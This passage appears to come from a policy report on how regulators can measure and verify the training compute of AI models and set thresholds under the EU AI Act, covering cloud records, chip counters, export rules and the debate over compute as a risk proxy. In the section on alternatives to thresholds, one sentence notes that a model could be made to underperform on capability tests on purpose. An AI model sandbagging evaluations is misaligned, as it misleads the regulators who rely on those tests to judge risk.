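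| Cluster | Power consumption, network traffic between machines | Yes |
| Individual machines | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some do |
| The customer's work | Code, training data, model settings | No |

A cloud provider can use billing records to calculate the most compute a customer could have used, without knowing anything about the model. Suppose a developer rents 1,000 H100s for 50 days, or 1.2 million GPU-hours. Even if the chips ran at their FP8 peak the whole time, they would perform only 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so no run on that cluster alone could exceed 10²⁵ FLOP.

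For a larger cluster, the provider needs to know how busy the chips were. Even then, its estimate is an upper limit for any one model, because the customer may also have used the chips for experiments or to run finished models. In a project like Olmo 3, where development work took most of the GPU-hours, a provider that saw only the total could not tell how much of it went into producing the released models.

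Software can help separate training from other work using patterns in power, network traffic and chip use. *Governing Through the Cloud* cites classifiers that distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. The researchers mostly ran the workloads themselves, on a small range of hardware, so accuracy could be lower in a commercial data centre. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake leads to a report to the regulator. If 5% of ordinary jobs triggered a false alarm, a provider running 1,000 of them would have 50 false alarms to investigate.

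Cloud records can support or contradict the GPU-hours a developer declares, but they do not contain the parameter and token counts needed for a 6ND estimate. The records are also less independent when the developer and the cloud provider belong to the same company.

The legal obstacles are larger than the technical ones. Erben and colleagues find it unclear whether the AI Act gives the Commission access to cloud providers' data, and about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. As an alternative, they suggest that developers voluntarily ask their cloud provider for records and submit them as proof.

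### Inspections and repeated training steps

Inspectors can visit a data centre and count the chips, which shows how much compute was available. They would need a record of the training to find out what the chips did.

In a proposed method called proof of training, the developer regularly saves the model's parameters and records which data it used after each save. An inspector then repeats a few sections of the run and compares the results with the saved parameters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that existing versions of the method are not yet provably secure and that no production system can handle the largest runs.

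*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster. The records would be raw evidence of how the cluster was used, which inspectors could later compare with the developer's claims. The method applies only to clusters the inspectors know about.

### Finding customers and clusters

A regulator looking for undeclared training runs can start by listing who has enough chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* estimates that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days to reach 10²⁶ operations at 34% utilisation. The same calculation with the H100's BF16 peak of 989 teraFLOP/s gives a number closer to 38,000. Few customers rent even 38,000, so a provider could examine each one closely.

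Cloud providers already hold much of the information needed for customer checks, including names, identity documents, bank details and tax numbers. Banks make similar checks to prevent money laundering. These checks can show who rents a large cluster and who owns the company renting it, but not what the customer trains. Erben and colleagues find no clear legal basis in the AI Act for a scheme of customer checks, and an effective scheme would need countries outside the EU to cooperate.

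In the United States, President Trump revoked the order that required cloud companies to identify foreign customers training highly capable models. A new export rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires exporters to get a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or other listed countries.

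The rule sets this limit at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits per value. About 760 H100s reach this limit, and they would take just over a year to perform 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation. Data centre operators therefore have a reason to find out who owns their larger customers. However, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule's purpose as protecting existing export restrictions, and the rule is not a system for reporting training runs.

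Unlike customer checks, a register of large clusters could cover companies that own their chips. Erben and colleagues suggest building one from public announcements, chip makers' sales records and disclosure requirements like those in the revoked Executive Order 14110. An EU register would face the same problem as the customer checks, because most clusters and chip vendors are outside the EU.

Public information already provides part of such a register. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use data from Epoch AI on the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them, but has located only about 15% of the total in specific facilities. It searched only for large facilities, so a wider search could find more.

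Satellite images can help with checking, because large data centres have distinctive cooling equipment. In one test, an image classifier found every facility in its sample above 10 megawatts, which is enough to power about 10,000 H100s, but missed all the smaller ones. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days, so this method can find sites that could complete a training run of that size in a month. The result comes from a single analysis and assumes that nobody is hiding the facility. Finding a cluster shows only that its owner could have trained a large model.

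### Test results and whistleblowers

A regulator can also estimate a released model's compute from its benchmark scores, without access to chips or confidential records. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, and using the method to spot-check models that appear to be well below the threshold.

High scores are weak evidence of an undeclared run, because better data or algorithms can also raise scores. For example, a regulator that compared DeepSeek-V3 with the less efficient Llama 3 models could have wrongly suspected DeepSeek of under-reporting. Checking scores also requires a model to test, so it cannot reveal a run if the developer keeps the resulting model private.

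An employee may know about an undeclared run that outsiders cannot see. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act, so the main legal protection already exists. Erben and colleagues leave open whether employees of AI developers and cloud companies need more protection. A whistleblower can tell the regulator which records to request, but a lack of reports does not show that every run was declared.

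### Chips that count operations

A more direct check would have each chip count its own operations and produce a record that others can trust. The H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, memory traffic and power, according to Ansari. NVIDIA built them to help users find faults and improve performance, not to serve as evidence.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) concludes that current commercial GPUs, including the H100, have no sealed logs or tamper-evident usage monitoring. The machine's operator controls the readings, so an outsider has to trust the operator.

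Ansari compares three designs for a trustworthy meter:

- **Existing counters:** Chip makers could adapt the counters that GPUs already have. This is the cheapest option but offers the least security.
- **Many small security blocks:** Each block would track how much computation the chip still has permission to perform. With 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each, they would take up about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors.
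- **A separate processor:** A second processor in a protected enclosure would monitor the AI chip and the data it exchanges with other chips.

Petrie and Aarne (2025) develop the design with a separate processor in *Part II*, the technical part of a three-part report on hardware guarantees. One use would be to count the FLOP of a training run across many chips. For checking past use, they consider it enough for the enclosure to reveal tampering, so that nobody could interfere with many chips unnoticed. The processor's design would be public so that governments and companies could check it for hidden functions.

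Manufacturers could add the processor to existing machines, for example as part of a network card, or build it into new chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing the leading chip designs would take one to four years. Older chips would then remain useful for the largest models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Adding the processor to existing machines would be faster but might be less secure.

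Until such hardware exists, timing tests could provide some evidence of whether a GPU is in use. Monfared and colleagues send a GPU a calculation, such as a large matrix multiplication, and measure how long it takes to return the right answer. A slow answer can indicate that the GPU is busy with something else. They present these tests as indicators of activity, not proof. The tests also use computing time and electricity, and they do not produce a FLOP total for a training run.

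Even a perfect counter would include activation recomputation, failed experiments and any other work on the same chips, much of which the Commission's guidelines exclude. So the regulator would still need the developer's logs to decide which operations belong in the reported figure.

### Feasibility ratings in 2026

Ansari reviews 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware and rates how close each is to use. The table includes those most relevant to checking compute.

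| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud records, inspections, rough monitoring of power use |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Customer checks, chip registers |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Operation counters on chips, proof of training |
| Speculative | No clear way to build it | Training runs that start only with several parties' cryptographic approval |

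The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and they concern the technology more than the law. Cloud records are rated "currently deployable" because providers already keep them, even though the Commission may have no right to see them. Ansari cites an estimate that trustworthy counters on chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widely used. By April 2026, nobody had manufactured the designs with security blocks or a separate processor, or tested them against physical attacks.

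Koopmanschap and Barten review eight sets of proposals for verifying international agreements on AI. They judge that governments could track new chips, because very few companies can make them, and could control how chips are used in known facilities. If an agreement sets a lower compute limit, they expect that finding hidden facilities will be the first task to become unmanageable, because smaller facilities are harder to tell from ordinary buildings.

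Their confidence about known facilities rests partly on the option of cutting the power if monitoring fails. That could stop a prohibited run, but it would not help a regulator confirm how many FLOP a permitted run had used.

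## How much does a compute figure tell a reader or a regulator?

Researchers can use compute figures to compare how much arithmetic different models and training methods need for the same result. Regulators can use them to pick out models for closer scrutiny before release. Both need consistent figures, but researchers need more precise ones because they often look for small differences.

DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP counted in full, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ without attention. If a new method reached the same loss with 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, counted without attention, it would seem to use 12% less compute than the full DeepSeek-V3 figure. But it would use 9% more than DeepSeek-V3 when both are counted without attention.

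The rules for what a compute total includes can further distort the comparison. If a total leaves out the compute used to train a private teacher model, the method looks efficient, but a developer without such a teacher would need more compute to repeat it.

For regulators, small discrepancies matter only near a threshold, where the measurement convention can determine whether the legal duties apply to a model. The compute of leading training runs has grown about fourfold a year, so the average discrepancy between the two estimation methods, a factor of 1.4, equals about three months of growth. For this reason, Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, consider the exact details of measurement "not critical", which is true only for models far above or below a threshold.

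### The case for compute as a proxy

Heim and Koessler make the most detailed case for using training compute to select models. Their argument has three steps:

1. More compute usually lowers a model's loss.
2. A lower loss usually makes the model more capable.
3. A more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it, and more people will rely on it.

Some abilities get worse as models grow, and others seem to appear suddenly, so a compute figure is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Risk also depends on who wants to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute "only a very crude proxy for risk".

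Supporters of compute thresholds prefer compute to better proxies for practical reasons. A developer can calculate it before training, and a cloud company could help check the figure without seeing the model's design. With a given algorithm, a developer can't reduce compute without making the model less capable. Training with more compute also costs more, so a high threshold spares small companies.

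Their cost estimates, however, of $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP and $70 million for 10²⁶ at $1.80 per H100-hour, are too low. Seven million dollars buys 3.9 million GPU-hours, so the chips would have to average 72% of their BF16 peak to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. At 40%, reaching that lower threshold would cost about $12.6 million, which many companies could still afford.

Heim and Koessler want compute to serve only as an initial filter. Developers of models above the compute threshold would notify the regulator and test those models, and the test results would determine most of the safeguards. They compare this with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their risks.

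They consider the AI Act largely consistent with this approach. But the Act's threshold triggers more than notification and testing, so selecting a harmless model by mistake has more serious consequences than it would under a rule that required only notification.

### Hooker's objections and the replies

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that compute thresholds are shortsighted and will probably fail to reduce risk. At the time, she led Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI developer Cohere, which used her essay in a policy primer, *The Limits of Thresholds*.

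Hooker's main evidence is that small models increasingly beat much larger ones. Falcon 180B performs worse than Llama 3 8B, and BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, performs worse than Aya 23 8B. She attributes such gains to better data and training techniques.

These examples compare parameter counts, but the thresholds are set in operations. By the 6ND formula, an 8-billion-parameter model takes as much compute to train as a 180-billion-parameter one if it is trained on 22.5 times as many tokens. DeepSeek-V3 is better evidence for her point, since it outperforms Llama 3 70B with about half the training compute.

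Hooker also objects that no government has justified its choice of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations as a threshold, and that researchers are poor at predicting which abilities appear at which scale. When she wrote, no deployed model had been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, yet much smaller models already produced toxic text and leaked private data. Heim and Koessler answer that other rules should deal with such harms, whatever a model's compute.

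Her third objection is that vague definitions of FLOP create loopholes. The European Commission's guidelines have since closed some of them, but the US laws still leave much undefined.

Erben and colleagues reply to Hooker point by point. They accept that smaller models will catch up, but note that the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. They also say that changes to the threshold should reflect improvements in data quality. This is hard to reconcile with their proposal to raise the threshold, since better data lets developers reach the same capabilities with less compute.

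The proposal makes more sense given its aim of finding the 10–20 most advanced models at any time, rather than every model above a fixed level of capability. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a current model, supports that aim by arguing that the leading language models have consistently been those with the most training compute.

Hooker's evidence shows that a model trained with little compute can still be dangerous. The defenders argue that new dangers will probably appear first in the largest training runs. Both can be true, but the second depends on compute remaining a good guide to which models are most advanced.

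### Algorithmic progress and reinforcement learning

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) supports regulation based on compute but expects progress in hardware and software to make it less effective over time. As algorithms improve, developers can build an equally capable model with fewer operations. According to Erben and colleagues, the leading companies have tended to use the saved compute for larger runs. The largest runs can therefore still produce the most capable models, while models trained at any fixed compute threshold become increasingly capable.

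Reinforcement learning is a harder problem for compute figures. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures.

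The later stages can add substantially to a model's capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, respectively. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

This is a problem for Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pretraining. They argued in 2024 that scaling research had linked performance to pretraining compute, that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total, and that developers would otherwise have to repeat the calculation for every new version. But they also cited estimates that post-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. The Commission includes the later stages in its count, but a FLOP of reinforcement learning still isn't equivalent to a FLOP of pretraining.

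In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov (2026) estimates how much progress is possible without better pretraining. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, capability scores rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores overall (95% confidence interval: 35–75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to closed models.

### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

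In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes pretraining loss as a common yardstick for developers and a basis for shared safety standards. OpenAI reports the loss as log-perplexity, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the text that comes next.

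METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, then analysed the figures, which cover 13 models tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

Scaling laws would predict a slowdown if compute grew steadily, because each tenfold increase lowers the loss by less than the one before. Either OpenAI suddenly used much more compute for pretraining, its methods improved sharply, or both.

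gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI was catching up. On this account, the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of ordinary research progress and used computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. The post presents this as the explanation to beat, without claiming that it is definitely true.

A regulator tracking FLOP would have expected the fall in loss if extra compute caused most of it, but would have had little warning if better methods did. METR's chart plots loss against release date, so it can't separate the two causes. Figures for the training compute of each of the 13 models, counted in the same way, would help separate them.

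The loss is also an imperfect guide to capability. Two capability indices show no matching break in trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, which the loss does not measure.

### Computation at the time of use

A model can also perform better if it does more computation for each question, for example by reasoning longer or by producing many answers and choosing the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that the thresholds in the AI Act and the revoked US executive order ignore this. Developers can also add tools and memory to turn a modest model into a capable agent, or compress a model to run on consumer hardware. Ansari concludes that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier.

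Adding this computation to the training total would not solve the problem. If DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters, wrote 1,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each to one question, it would use 7.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, at 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. That is about one part in 4.5 million of its pretraining compute. The extra computation might greatly improve the final answer, but it would not change a total rounded to two significant figures.

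A separate threshold for use would also be difficult because, as *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes, it would depend on how someone uses the model as well as on the model. A developer can't know before release how much computation each customer will use. However, the same paper argues that a model at the level of GPT-4 might make little use of 100,000 times as much computation per question without substantial further research.

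Erben and colleagues exclude computation by users from their proposed threshold unless it forms part of training. Ansari would keep training thresholds as a first screen and add rules for deployed models.

### Alternatives to a compute threshold

Capability tests are a more direct measure than compute of what regulators care about, but they can't be run until there is a model to test. Erben and colleagues add that results depend on how the tester words the questions, and that a developer could make a model underperform on purpose. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

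A threshold based on training cost would have to change as computing gets cheaper, and developers could disagree about which salaries and experiments to include. Pretraining loss tracks capability more closely than FLOP does, but it doesn't reflect what reinforcement learning adds. Lorica reports Anthropic's objection that limits on pretraining would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. A compute threshold that counted only pretraining would create the same incentive.

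### How many models will pass the thresholds

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed fixed thresholds. They project the world's total AI compute, assume that developers use 30–40% of it to train released models, and divide that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets. The first two forecast columns are running totals.

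| Year | Above 10²⁵ FLOP by year-end | Above 10²⁶ FLOP by year-end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

In April 2025, Epoch AI counted about 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and two above 10²⁶. Six of the 30 had appeared in the previous two months. At that pace, the total would have reached about 55 by the end of 2025 and would be about 90 by the end of 2026, which is above the median forecasts but within their intervals. An exact count for 2026 isn't possible because many developers do not disclose their compute.

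The number of models covered by the AI Act will differ from the forecast. Some of the forecast models are not available in the EU or may not be general-purpose, while companies that modify existing models could add to the total.

Erben and colleagues also extrapolate from Epoch AI's data, but with far less certainty. Across three dates from August 2025 to August 2026, their intervals for the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP range from 25 to 2,007, which is too wide to be much help to a regulator planning its staffing.

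### Thresholds relative to the largest run

The last column of the table shows the effect of a threshold that moves with the largest training run. The number of new models above it stays at around 15 a year, which would make the regulator's workload more predictable. The largest known run is Grok 4, at an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A threshold at one tenth of that would be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Llama 3.1 405B would fall below it.

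This approach is weak because everyone's duties depend on one figure, which may be an outsider's estimate. If the estimate for Grok 4 were wrong by a factor of three, the correct threshold could be anywhere from 1.7 × 10²⁵ to 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Erben and colleagues also warn that developers would find it harder to plan, and that leading companies could time their disclosures to move the threshold.

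Hooker proposes a different moving threshold, set at a percentile of the models released each year, and would combine compute with other measures in a risk index. This cut-off would depend less on any single run, but it would fall if the regulator counted many more small models, even if the largest models stayed the same.

### 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP

Article 51(3) of the AI Act provides for updates to the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold as technology develops. Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10²⁶ FLOP, because they expect the current threshold to cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. Regulators could then examine fewer models more thoroughly. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities supports raising the threshold, since it refers to the most advanced models, and a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP used only about a fiftieth of the compute estimated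 for Grok 4.

Erben and colleagues want the threshold to identify 10–20 models. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 24 models will exceed the higher threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2026, and 47 by the end of 2027. The threshold would therefore probably have to rise again soon, and Erben and colleagues recommend reviewing it twice a year.

Erben and colleagues acknowledge that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP may be reasonable if regulators want to cover a broader range of models. The lower threshold also leaves a margin for improvements that aren't reflected in compute figures. If post-training improves a model as much as five times the compute would, a model pretrained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could match one pretrained with 10²⁶ FLOP that had no post-training. The higher threshold would exclude the first model unless the Commission designated it separately.

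The choice of threshold depends partly on whether missing a dangerous model is worse than regulating a harmless one. Raising the threshold makes sense if the Commission can find dangerous models below it by other means. If it lacks good capability tests or enough staff to run them, the lower threshold is safer, although it imposes costs on developers whose models turn out to be harmless.

### What energy figures add

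A FLOP total doesn't show how efficiently the hardware performed the arithmetic, so a researcher who wants to know whether a new method saves electricity has to measure electricity use. A method with fewer operations may save little if the GPUs spend the saved time waiting for data.

Energy figures can also cover a model's development, training and use in a single unit. A training total leaves out inference, experiments and other work besides training released models. Kumar and Manning assume that this work takes up 60% of AI compute in 2025 and 2026, though estimates of the share vary widely.

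Energy would be a worse measure than compute for deciding which models a rule covers, because chips become more efficient. The H100s that trained Llama 3.1 405B performed roughly four times as many operations per kilowatt-hour as the V100s that trained GPT-3, assuming that Meta's servers used as much power per GPU as those that trained Olmo 3. Developers could therefore train larger and larger models while staying under a fixed energy threshold.
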